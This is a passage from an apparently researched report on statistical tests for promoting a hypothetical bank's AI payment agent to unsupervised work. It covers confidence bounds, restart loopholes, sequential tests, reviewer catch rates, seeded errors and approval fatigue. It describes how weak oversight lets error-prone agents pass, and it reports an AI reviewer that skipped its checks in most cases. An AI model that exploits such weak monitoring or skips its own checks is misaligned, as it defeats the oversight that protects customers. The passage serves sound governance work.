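The simplest improvement is to compare the institution's maximum error rate with the upper confidence bound on the system's error rate, instead of with the observed rate. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for authorizing AI systems, requires the institution to set this maximum before the test. The claim that the system meets it counts as "supported" only if the upper bound is at or below the maximum. If the bound is higher, the claim is "unresolved", which Srivastava stresses is not the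 same as safe.

In an invented example, testers try 25 times to push an over-limit refund through and fail every time. The claim that such attempts succeed at most 10% of the time is still unresolved, because the upper bound on the success rate is 13.7%. After 60 failed attempts, the bound falls to 6.0% and the claim is supported. This calculation is ordinary statistics, but nobody has yet tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions.

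If the hypothetical bank requires a one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate of at most 1%, the agent can make no more than 1 error in 500 repairs, or 12 in 2,000. An agent with a true error rate above 1% would pass no more than 5% of the time. An agent whose measured accuracy stays at exactly 99% will never pass, however many cases it handles, because the upper bound on its error rate stays above 1%.

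Good agents often fail as well. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the tolerance, would pass only 29% of the time on 500 cases and 79% of the time on 2,000. Failing doesn't necessarily mean an agent is bad, so it helps to have a third possible verdict besides pass and fail.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes exactly that. AgentAssay is a framework for testing whether an AI agent still works after a change, and its rule needs only a required accuracy and a confidence interval for the agent's actual accuracy:

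- **Pass:** the whole interval is at or above the required accuracy.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is below it.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval includes accuracies on both sides.

In Bhardwaj's example, the required accuracy is 85% and the agent gets 90% of trials right. The lower end of the confidence interval is about 79% after 50 trials and about 83% after 100, so the verdict is inconclusive both times. After 200 trials, the lower end is just above 85%, and the agent passes.

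If the required accuracy is 99%, the repair agent's score of 495 out of 500 is inconclusive, because the interval of 97.7% to 99.6% includes 99%. On 2,000 repairs, the agent would pass with 11 errors or fewer, fail with 29 or more, and get an inconclusive result with 12 to 28. (The limit is 11 rather than 12 mainly because AgentAssay uses a two-sided interval. It also uses the Wilson interval, a close approximation to the exact one.) An agent with an inconclusive result stays under supervision while the clerk checks more cases.

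AgentAssay's trials are repeated runs of the same scenario, while the bank's 500 repairs are different payments. The rule works for both, but a pass on repeated runs shows only that the agent handles one situation consistently. The bank also needs to know how the agent handles the variety of payments in its queue. Bhardwaj tested the framework on online shopping, customer support and code generation. Those experiments measured how well it detects a decline in performance, not whether agents that pass are safe to promote.

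An average can still hide the important errors, so the bank also needs separate figures for different kinds of payment and error. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) recommends splitting a single pass or fail into three results: whether the agent used its tools correctly, whether it completed the task and whether the outcome was right. For a repaired payment, these could be whether the agent looked up the right record, whether it filled in every field and whether the money reached the right account.

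In the mixed-difficulty example, separate figures show that the agent is much less accurate on hard payments. Four errors in 1,900 easy payments give an interval of 0.06% to 0.5% for the error rate, and 16 errors in 100 hard ones give 9% to 25%. The bank should choose the groups before it sees the results, and shouldn't choose too many. With ten groups of 50 payments, each group would be too small to give a conclusive result.

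The bank also has to stop a good result in one group from making up for a bad result in another. Hsu and colleagues do this with "floors", which are minimum results set before the test. An agent that misses a safety floor fails even if its average performance is high. They also keep the measurements separate, whereas AWS combines them into a weighted score, which is how an agent with a 14% error rate could qualify. AgentAssay has a similar rule for scenarios, under which an agent that fails one scenario in a set fails the whole set.

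### When a simple threshold is good enough

A plain 99% rule is easy for everyone at the bank to understand, it requires no checks beyond those the clerk already makes, and an auditor can recount the errors in an afternoon. A more complicated rule gives the payments department more choices, some of which will happen to favour promotion. A simple threshold works well with 2,000 checked repairs of roughly similar difficulty and errors that are easy to reverse. Under those conditions, it would almost never promote the agent with a 2% error rate.

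A 99% accuracy threshold works badly for small samples, mixed work or irreversible errors, and no threshold can make up for a grader who misses mistakes. The bank can fix most of these problems with a rule that still only requires the clerk and the auditor to count. Its statisticians can do the calculation once and turn it into a limit, such as "no more than 12 wrong repairs in the next 2,000", with separate limits for hard payments and misdirected money. The limit for misdirected money should depend on the losses the bank can bear, and confirming that an error is very rare can take thousands of cases without that error.

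## What does an unbroken run of correct transactions prove?

A consecutive-transaction test requires an unbroken run of correct transactions instead of a minimum accuracy percentage. It can be stricter or much laxer than a 99% threshold, depending on how long the run must be and what the bank does after an error.

### The zero-error rule

If an agent's true error rate is e and the cases are independent, its chance of getting N right in a row is (1 − e)^N. An agent with a 10% error rate has a 35% chance of getting ten right in a row, so a run of ten is poor evidence that an agent's error rate is below 10%.

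To work out what a clean run does rule out, the bank picks a small probability d and finds the error rate at which the run would have had only that chance of happening:

(1 − e)^N = d

The bank can then conclude, with confidence 1 − d, that the true error rate is no higher than e. Solving for e gives the bound after N clean cases, e = 1 − d^(1/N). Solving for N gives the number of consecutive clean cases the bank needs, N = ln d / ln(1 − e), rounded up. The formula for e is the exact upper confidence bound for an accuracy score, with the number of errors set to zero.

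| Clean cases in a row | Highest error rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 149 | 2% | 2% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |
| 598 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last column approximates the 95% bound without logarithms. After N clean cases, the bound is roughly 3/N, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. The approximation is good for more than about 30 cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct could still have a long-run rate as high as one in 33.

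Bank supervisors use the same formula. US national bank examiners following the OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* handbook (2020) check 299 items to show with 95% confidence that exceptions are below 1%. They need 230 items for 90% confidence and 459 for 99%. The handbook covers things like loan files, not AI agents, but a bank that uses the rule won't have to explain it to its supervisor.

The OCC also requires examiners to pick the items at random, and a run of consecutive payments is not a random sample. The hypothetical agent processes 299 payments in about three working days, so a clean run from Tuesday to Thursday is weak evidence of how it will perform at the end of the month.

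Taneja and Weber (2026) write in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that a common rule lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. They are the Pheo researchers behind the Digital Apprentice rule, and their company sells the approval system that the paper describes. They correctly object that nobody derived the number ten from anything, and that ten approvals can't distinguish an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails.

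### What the bound does not mean

After ten clean approvals, the bound of 25.9% is the highest error rate that is still plausible, not the chance that the eleventh action will be wrong. Taneja and Weber calculate that chance as 1 in 12, or 8.3%, if the bank starts out thinking every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators' guidance uses this kind of bound, the rule of three, to estimate how common a side effect is when nobody in the trials had it, which can make some side effects look more common than they are.

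A 95% confidence level means that an agent with an error rate at the 1% limit would pass only 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that 95% of the agents that pass are good. Suppose the bank tests ten versions of its agent, nine with error rates just above 1% and one with an error rate of 0.2%. Each of the nine has nearly a 5% chance of handling 299 cases without an error, and the good one has a 55% chance. Roughly 45% of the versions that pass will have error rates above 1%.

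The bound is also a rate per action, while the bank's losses depend on the total number of errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unsupervised actions produce five errors on average and have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one. Taneja and Weber therefore advise starting from the number of errors that is acceptable over a whole period. If the hypothetical bank can tolerate one misdirected payment a quarter, the acceptable rate is one in 6,000 payments. Showing that the agent meets this rate at 95% confidence takes almost 18,000 payments with none misdirected, or nine months of work.

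*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. Littlewood and Wright would prefer a requirement about future failures, because being 99% sure of a failure rate doesn't establish how likely the reactor is to run for a year without the software failing.

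If every error rate is equally likely at the start, then after N clean cases the chance that the next m will all be clean is (N + 1) / (N + m + 1). After 299 clean repairs, the hypothetical agent has only a 13% chance of repairing a month's 2,000 payments without an error. For a 95% chance, it would need about 38,000 clean repairs, which would take 19 months. The bank tolerates 20 wrong repairs, so it doesn't need an error-free month. But it might well want a month in which no money goes to the wrong account, and 299 clean repairs offer very little reassurance about that.

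### Restarting the count

Suppose the hypothetical bank will promote its agent after 299 correct repairs in a row, and the agent's true error rate is 1%, right at the limit. On any one attempt, the agent has about a 5% chance of finishing the run. But if the clerk simply starts counting again after each error, the agent will get there eventually. With p as the chance of getting a case right, the average number of cases it needs is:

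(1 − p^N) / ((1 − p) × p^N)

For p = 0.99 and N = 299, this comes to about 1,900 cases, or roughly a month's work. The agent has a 65% chance of qualifying within its first 2,000 cases.

By the time the agent qualifies, it will have made an average of 19 errors in about 1,900 cases. That full record would give an upper bound of nearly 1.5% on its error rate, and nobody would promote the agent on that basis. The restarting count uses only the last 299 cases.

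Restarts do less harm when the agent is much worse than the limit. An agent with a 1.5% error rate needs about 6,000 cases on average to pass the test, or three months. At 2%, it needs about 21,000, or more than ten months. The restarting test will keep a very inaccurate agent under supervision for a long time, but it can't distinguish a borderline agent from a good one.

Littlewood and Wright found the same flaw in the reactor case. Under the proposed rule, if the software failed during the test, engineers would fix the fault and run the same test again from the beginning. The rule was less cautious than it seemed because it ignored the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes, so the software would pass eventually even if nobody fixed anything.

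A bank can keep the simple count if it limits the number of attempts and requires a longer clean run in each. If an agent with a 1% error rate gets three attempts at 408 clean cases, instead of unlimited attempts at 299, its total chance of passing is about 5%. The bank has to put both the number of attempts and the length of the run in writing before the trial. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkout tills. If developers must commit to a setting before a zero-failure test, someone also has to define what happens when the software fails.

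### Different runs for different actions

Taneja and Weber replace the flat rule of ten with a run whose length depends on the action. In their examples, which involve software agents, an agent needs 29 clean approvals to edit documentation if the operator tolerates a 10% failure rate, 59 to run ordinary system commands at 5%, and 149 to change business logic at 2%. No run is long enough for destructive commands or changes to access rights, because a clean record doesn't make their effects recoverable. By that standard, the hypothetical agent might never qualify to release payments alone. These groups are only a proposal, and Pheo's product applies one threshold to every kind of action.

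The researchers also use the restart formula to calculate how many human approvals each run takes. An agent needs 202 approvals on average to reach a run of 29, 392 to reach 59 and 965 to reach 149. They treat these figures as a measure of the human attention the rule requires, and concede that it requires too much for rare actions. But the figures assume an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit, so they also show how quickly a borderline agent would pass. An agent with an error rate of 0.2% would need far fewer approvals, about 174 to reach a run of 149.

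These run lengths are all minimums, because similar cases in a row provide less evidence than independent ones, and the number of approvals depends partly on the reviewer as well as on the agent's accuracy.

The chance of a wrong pass grows with the number of task categories tested. If an operator tests 100 at 95% confidence, Taneja and Weber expect about five to pass wrongly, with a 99.4% chance of at least one. This pessimistically assumes that the agent's error rate is at the limit in all 100. But it also assumes one attempt per category, which understates the risk because their own system restarts the count and lets the agent try again. With 299-case runs and a 1% error rate, about 65 of the 100 would pass within 2,000 cases each, and the rest would pass eventually.

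The standard remedy is to divide the 5% risk among the categories. With 100 categories, each gets a risk of 0.05%, and the run needed to rule out a 1% error rate grows from 299 transactions to 757. If the hypothetical bank split its 2,000 monthly payments evenly into 100 categories, each would have 20 payments a month, and a run of 757 would take more than three years.

### Good agents that fail

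If the bank allows only one attempt, it will reject many agents it should accept. An agent with a 0.2% error rate makes four errors a month against a tolerance of 20, but it still has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 299 cases.

The clerk's mistakes also affect the result. If the clerk wrongly rejects one correct repair in 500, a perfect agent fails the test as often as an agent that gets one repair in 500 wrong. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues still prefer zero-failure tests to tests that allow a few failures. They argue that when a test allows failures, nobody can tell whether the failures come from a weak system or bad test material. They therefore recommend using high-quality test material and allowing no failures. That is reasonable for a library of photographs that people can check in advance, but a payment queue contains whatever customers send, including ambiguous cases.

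A single outlier can also determine the result. In one simulation, the software had to flag all 600 teenagers as possibly under age. One outlier raised the cut-off to an estimated age of 26.9, higher than the 25.1 needed for a separate group of 1,500.

### Allowing a few errors

The simplest fix is to run a longer trial and allow some errors. To rule out an error rate above 1% at 95% confidence, the bank can require no errors in 299 cases, at most one in 473, at most two in 628 or at most three in 773. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing under any of these rules, but an agent with a much lower error rate is much more likely to pass the longer trials.

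| Rule | Passes with a 1% error rate | Passes with 0.5% | Passes with 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 cases, no errors, one attempt | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 299 in a row, unlimited restarts | Always, after about 1,900 cases | Always, after about 700 | Always, after about 410 |
| 408 in a row, three attempts | 5% | 34% | 83% |
| 473 cases, up to one error | 5% | 32% | 76% |
| 628 cases, up to two errors | 5% | 39% | 87% |
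| 773 cases, up to three errors | 5% | 46% | 93% |
| Wald's sequential test | About 5% | About 49% | About 94% |

The bank has to choose one row and stick to it. If it starts with 299 cases, extends to 473 after an error and to 628 after a second, an agent with a 1% error rate would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. The OCC tells examiners who want to test more items to draw a new sample, and forbids them to change the tolerance once they have picked the items.

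A planned second round of testing makes both strong and weak candidates more likely to pass. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), from RAC, the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, gives an example in which engineers test 20 devices and, if 14 or 15 survive, test 20 more. The extra round raises the chance of accepting a good design, where 90% of devices survive, from 95.7% to 98.2%. On the same figures, it also raises the chance of accepting a bad design, where only 80% survive, from 63% to 67%.

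### Wald's sequential test

Some tests let the bank look at the results after every case. The statistician Abraham Wald set out the best-known one in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). A companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), explains that the tester first chooses how much risk of a wrong decision to accept, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide.

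The hypothetical bank would make four choices. It picks an error rate it wants to keep out (1%) and one it would be glad to promote (0.2%). It then accepts a 5% risk of promoting an agent with the 1% rate and a 10% risk of rejecting an agent with the 0.2% rate. The test runs as follows:

1. Start a running score at 1. The score is the likelihood of the results so far if the error rate is 1%, divided by their likelihood if it is 0.2%.
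2. After a correct case, multiply the score by 0.99 / 0.998, which lowers it by about 0.8%.
3. After an error, multiply the score by 0.01 / 0.002, or 5.
4. Promote the agent if the score falls to 0.05 / 0.90, or 0.056. End the trial and keep the agent under supervision if the score reaches 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. Otherwise, check another case.

With no errors, the agent passes after 360 cases. Each error adds about 200 more but doesn't wipe out the earlier record. One error can't end the trial, because it only multiplies the score by 5, but two errors in the first 122 cases will.

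The sequential test takes about 530 cases on average for an agent with a 0.2% error rate and about 310 for one with a 1% rate, compared with 773 for the fixed trial with similar risks. According to ISO's standard on sequential sampling (2006), sequential plans have the smallest average sample size of any plans with similar statistical properties.

Despite the saving, nobody can say in advance how long the trial will last, which makes it awkward for a manager to schedule the clerk. The length also depends heavily on the two error rates. If the bank wanted to tell 1% apart from 0.5%, a flawless agent would need 574 cases rather than 360. And if the payments department restarts the test each time the agent fails, the restart problem applies here just as much.

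### Updating on the whole record

In a Bayesian method, the bank starts with a prior, which is its opinion about the error rate expressed in numbers before the trial, and updates it after every case. If the prior treats every error rate as equally likely, the bank needs 298 clean cases to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, almost the same number as under the ordinary rule.

The method differs more after an error, because the earlier cases still count. With one error, the bank needs 472 cases in total. If the error came on case 100, the agent must get the next 372 right, which is a harder test than the original. After an error on case 298, near the end of the original test, it needs only 174 more correct cases.

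Littlewood and Wright worked out this rule for the reactor. A failure on the 1,000th simulated emergency would require 5,635 more without a failure, while a failure on the 4,602nd would require only 2,033. They didn't like that a late failure made the next test shorter. When they instead expressed the requirement as the probability of no failures over a future period, every failure made the next test longer than the original.

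Their model assumes that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. They admit that a bad repair could make the software worse, but they have no way to include this. The problem is bigger for an AI agent. If the bank rewrites the agent's instructions after each error, the earlier cases come from a different configuration, and combining them with the new ones may be a mistake.

The result also depends on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when no errors have been observed, and argues for using whatever information is available. The hypothetical bank would need 298 clean cases with the even prior, but only about 190 with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice. If it expected a 2% error rate and gave that expectation the weight of 100 cases, it would need 374. All three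 are defensible, so someone outside the payments department should choose the prior before the trial.

A bank that checks after every case and stops once it is 95% sure will also promote more than 5% of agents whose true error rate is 1%. If it allows up to two errors, it will promote about 9% of them, the same as if it kept extending a fixed trial. A Bayesian wouldn't call this a mistake, because the method measures how confident the bank should be rather than how often the rule would pass a borderline agent. A risk committee that wants to cap wrong promotions should use a fixed trial or Wald's test.

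For ordinary payment repair, the fixed trial of 773 cases with up to three errors allowed is probably the best choice. It takes the hypothetical agent about eight working days and is easy to understand. Wald's test would save two or three days, which is hardly enough to justify the extra explanation. But in a category with 20 payments a month, Wald's test would let a good agent finish in about 27 months on average instead of 39.

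## Does a good record under supervision predict performance without it?

Accuracy thresholds and consecutive-transaction tests both depend on counting an agent's errors. While the agent is supervised, the bank can count only the errors its reviewer notices, and the reviewer is removed once the agent may act without approval. A good record therefore predicts good unsupervised performance only if the bank also knows how many errors the reviewer misses.

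### What the record leaves out

The catch rate is the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer notices. If the reviewer never rejects a correct proposal, then:

recorded error rate = true error rate × catch rate

Suppose the hypothetical payment-repair agent gets 4% of its repairs wrong, the bank's threshold is 1%, and the clerk catches 20% of the errors. In a month of 2,000 payments, the agent makes 80 errors. The clerk catches 16 and approves the other 64. The record shows only the 16 errors, a rate of 0.8%, so the agent passes the threshold.

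| Catch rate | Errors the clerk catches | Recorded error rate | Wrong payments released under supervision | Wrong payments released after promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 4.0% | 0 | 80 |
| 80% | 64 | 3.2% | 16 | 80 |
| 50% | 40 | 2.0% | 40 | 80 |
| 20% | 16 | 0.8% | 64 | 80 |

The agent is the same in every row, but its record improves as the clerk catches fewer errors. With the least attentive clerk, the bank already releases 64 wrong payments a month while believing that it meets a tolerance of 20, so promotion adds only 16. With a clerk who catches 80% of the errors, promotion would multiply the number of wrong payments by five.

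Better statistics don't correct for errors the clerk misses, just as they don't correct for an imperfect AI judge. A trial that allows three errors in 773 cases should almost never pass an agent with a 4% error rate, but if the clerk catches only 20% of the errors, the agent passes 13% of the time. A tired clerk can also make the agent appear to improve. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 20% during the trial while the true error rate stays at 4%, the recorded error rate falls from 3.2% to 0.8%, and the agent meets both the improvement check and a 1% error ceiling in the Digital Apprentice rule.

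Wrong rejections have the opposite effect. If the clerk also rejects 0.5% of the correct repairs, the recorded error rate rises to about 1.3%.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge analysed what happens when a machine takes over a task and leaves a person to supervise it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treated over-reliance on machines as a problem of attention. Hsu and colleagues summarize this literature as showing that people who monitor a competent automated system become slow, disengaged and prone to approving by reflex.

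Recent experiments give some idea of how many errors reviewers miss. *EduPanel* (2026) planted wrong ratings among an AI system's correct ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. If reviewers catch 44% of errors, a recorded error rate of 1% would mean a true rate of about 2.3%, before any allowance for false alarms.

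*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment on tutoring decisions. When the AI suggested the wrong label, tutors were wrong about 66% of the time and online participants about 76%. People who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on those questions. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomized experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it.

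Other reviewers do better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people using an AI assistant to check whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a claim. These reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt them.

None of these people were repairing payments, so the hypothetical bank can't use a catch rate from these studies. It can't rely on the clerk's own confidence either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

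### Evidence from lending

The best evidence from finance is about loans. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender where an AI model recommends whether to lend, how much and at what rate, and a loan officer makes the final decision. They compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with the profit they estimated the lender would have made by following the AI. On average, the officers increased profit.

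The officers' contribution varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent. It was smaller when officers seemed to distrust the AI for no good reason, and at peak hours and around national holidays, which the researchers used as signs of mental fatigue. These effects ranged from 3.8% to 23.8% of the standard deviation, or roughly 0.2% to 1.4% of the amount lent. In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Fatigue and distrust reduced the officers' contribution more after that change, so paying reviewers for good decisions doesn't necessarily keep them alert.

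*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan evaluations with an algorithm that was already very accurate. Lu explained the results in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026). Human evaluators improved on the algorithm by correcting a small number of its mistakes, often where its reasons seemed to contradict each other. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent. Evaluators who disagreed too much made the decisions worse.

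Both studies show that people can add something to a good model. But the Chinese loan officers spent about 30 minutes interviewing each applicant and got information the AI didn't have. The hypothetical clerk spends three minutes on a payment and has mostly the same information as the agent.

People can also miss one kind of error completely. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the developers had programmed the AI to be fair. A bank therefore needs separate catch rates for its most serious errors, because a clerk might catch 90% of misspelled references but only 10% of payments to the wrong bank.

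### Why the catch rate falls

The share of errors that human reviewers catch in the first week of a trial may overstate the share they catch by the sixth month. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers who submitted 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents for public software projects over seven months in 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last.

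In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. The agents' submissions stayed about the same size, so simpler work doesn't explain the change either.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the study didn't directly measure code quality. Reviewers did change their behaviour as they gained experience with agents, but the study doesn't show how many more errors they missed.

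Dell'Acqua uses a formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* to argue that people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI improves, so a person working with a very good AI can produce worse results than one working with a mediocre AI. He tested the formal model's predictions on 181 professional recruiters reviewing résumés. Patrick Hall of George Washington University says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that if you check every day and "nothing's wrong, your brain will tune out."

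According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity have identified "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability. Users get so used to confirmation prompts that they stop reading them.

Replacing the clerk with an AI reviewer doesn't automatically solve this. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check AI drafts of figures from company accounts, some of which contained a planted error. When the prompt truthfully said that 2% of drafts were wrong, the model checked nothing in about three out of four cases. With one lookup, it caught a third of the errors, and with nine it caught them all. But a bank can require software to make all nine lookups every time, which is harder to enforce with a person.

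### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a deliberately wrong proposal that the bank puts in front of a reviewer to measure the catch rate. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks, and Hsu and colleagues suggest a similar test for habituation. The hypothetical bank could do it like this:

1. Someone outside the payments department takes old payments whose correct repair is known and writes wrong repairs for them, modelled on the agent's real mistakes.
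2. The software mixes them into the clerk's normal queue, unmarked, at different times of day.
3. If the clerk approves one, the software blocks it before any money moves.
4. The bank divides the number caught by the number seeded. It leaves the seeded cases out of the agent's own record.
5. It divides the agent's recorded error rate by the catch rate.

If the clerk catches 10 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 20%. The corrected error rate is then 0.8% / 0.2, or 4%, which is four times the 1% tolerance the agent seemed to meet.

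Fifty cases give only a rough estimate. The exact 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 10% to 34%, which puts the corrected error rate between 2.4% and 8%. The count of 16 recorded errors is uncertain as well. But even at the most favourable end of both intervals, the corrected error rate is 1.4%, which is still too high, so the bank can reject the agent on this rough estimate.

Seeded errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. If the EduPanel experts were checking the agent, seeding obvious errors would give an estimated catch rate of 55% and an estimated true error rate of 1.5%, while seeding subtle ones would give 29% and 2.8%. Easy seeds make both the clerk and the agent look better, which helps the payments department, so someone outside it should write them. Srivastava warns that seeding is expensive and that people can game it, for example if clerks learn to recognize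 the old payments and warn each other.

Seeding can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. Clerks who know that some proposals are traps will probably pay more attention, at least for a while. If they do, the catch rate doesn't describe the months before seeding began. The bank should apply the rate only to the agent's record from the period when seeding was in use.

A check that takes less work uses errors that surface later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people find each defect during review, after review or once the work is in use. Suppose the clerk catches 16 wrong repairs in a month, and complaints and returned payments later reveal another 24. The clerk caught 16 of the 40 known errors, so the catch rate is at most 40%. Because customers don't report every error, the true rate could be much lower, and in the example it is 20%.

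### Approval times, edits and rejections

Other warning signs can be found in the approval log with little extra work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers fail to slow down when the agent's work gets more complex. If the hypothetical clerk's typical approval time drops from three minutes to 15 seconds, monthly review time falls from 100 hours to about eight, which a manager could easily mistake for efficiency.

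The bank should time how long the clerk has the payment open. In the code-review study, the typical time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think the submissions were mostly waiting in a queue.

Low edit and rejection rates are harder to interpret. A careful clerk who checks an agent with a 0.5% error rate will approve 99.5% of its proposals, but a clerk who hardly reads them might approve just as many. Lu's evaluators worked best when they disagreed selectively. So the log can give the bank reason to suspect careless review, but the bank still needs to seed errors to find out what the clerk misses.

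Hsu and colleagues nonetheless classify the agent one tier higher, at T3, if the log shows consistently reflexive approval, even when the software still requires a click for every action. On this view, the hypothetical bank with the 20% catch rate has already left supervised operation without anyone deciding to. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a vendor's submission to the Financial Stability Board, calls this "oversight-decay risk".

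The T3 label may even be too generous. A T3 agent can detect uncertain cases and pass them to a person. An agent designed for constant supervision may never have needed that ability, so it may have no fallback when the clerk stops paying attention.

Better approval screens can help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of the 105, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts showed a command without its effect on the files. A clerk who sees only "change bank code" can't see the effect of the change either. The screen should show the name and country of the receiving bank before and after the repair.

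Srivastava's R-BED combines these signs into one test of human oversight. It doesn't count a human reviewer as a control until someone has measured these things at a realistic workload:

- **Detection:** how many seeded errors the reviewer catches.
- **Automation bias:** how often the reviewer approves recommendations that are known to be wrong.
- **False intervention:** how often the reviewer rejects correct recommendations. A person who blocks everything catches every error but is useless.
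- **Time and workload:** whether the reviewer approves nearly everything very quickly.
- **Escalation speed:** whether a warning reaches someone before the harm begins.
- **Authority:** whether the reviewer can actually block or reverse the action.
- **Independence:** whether someone other than the team that builds or runs the system does the measuring.

The claim that oversight works is "supported" only if it meets every criterion after allowing for uncertainty. Suppose the bank requires a catch rate of at least 80%. With 50 seeded errors, the clerk must catch at least 45, because the one-sided 95% lower bound at 45 is just above 80%. Catching 40 to 44 leaves the claim "unresolved", and catching fewer than 40 refutes it.

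### Blind parallel processing

The bank can avoid dividing by an uncertain catch rate if the clerk no longer checks the agent's answers. In blind parallel processing, the agent and the clerk repair the same payment without seeing each other's answers. Software compares the answers, and the payment goes out if they match. Otherwise, another person works out which is right without knowing which came from the agent.

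This removes the agent's influence on the clerk, the kind of influence that misled many participants in *AI Knows Best?*. It also gives the bank the clerk's error rate on the same work, which it can compare with the agent's.

This method takes longer because the clerk has to do the repair instead of just approving it. If a repair by hand takes six minutes, a trial of 773 payments takes the clerk about 77 hours, compared with 39 hours for three-minute approvals. The third person's time is additional. This is a small amount of time to spend on a decision that would save 80 to 90 hours every month.

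The third person also needs a clear standard. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged whether 125 agent actions were risky and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding whether a mismatched name is suspicious is much closer to those judgments than checking whether a payment reached the right account, a more factual question that the beneficiary's bank can often answer.

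Matching answers can still be wrong. If the agent gets 4% of payments wrong, the clerk gets 2% wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on fewer than two payments in 2,000. But a misleading record could lead both to make the same mistake. When Srivastava doesn't know whether two controls fail independently, he assumes they could fail together as often as the more reliable one fails, which here is 2% of the time. If the agent and clerk gave the same wrong answer each time this happened, comparing their answers would show a 2% error rate for the agent instead of 4%. The bank can reduce this risk by having someone check a random sample of the matching answers with the receiving banks.

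Blind parallel processing is probably the best of these methods for deciding whether to promote the agent, because it measures the agent's performance separately from the reviewer's. Seeded errors are more useful while the bank still depends on the clerk to stop wrong payments.

### Related cases count for less

Five hundred similar payments are not 500 independent pieces of evidence, even if a reviewer checks every one perfectly. An agent that has the wrong bank code for one supplier may get every payment to that supplier wrong. Likewise, 20 correct payments to a supplier show little more than the first one did, because they all use the same bank code.

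Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of cases. With n cases, m related cases per counterparty and a correlation of ρ between the results for the same counterparty, the formula is:

effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The correlation is 0 if the results for a counterparty are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. If the hypothetical bank checks 500 payments, 20 for each of 25 counterparties, and the correlation is 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 500 payments then provide about as much information as 104 independent ones.

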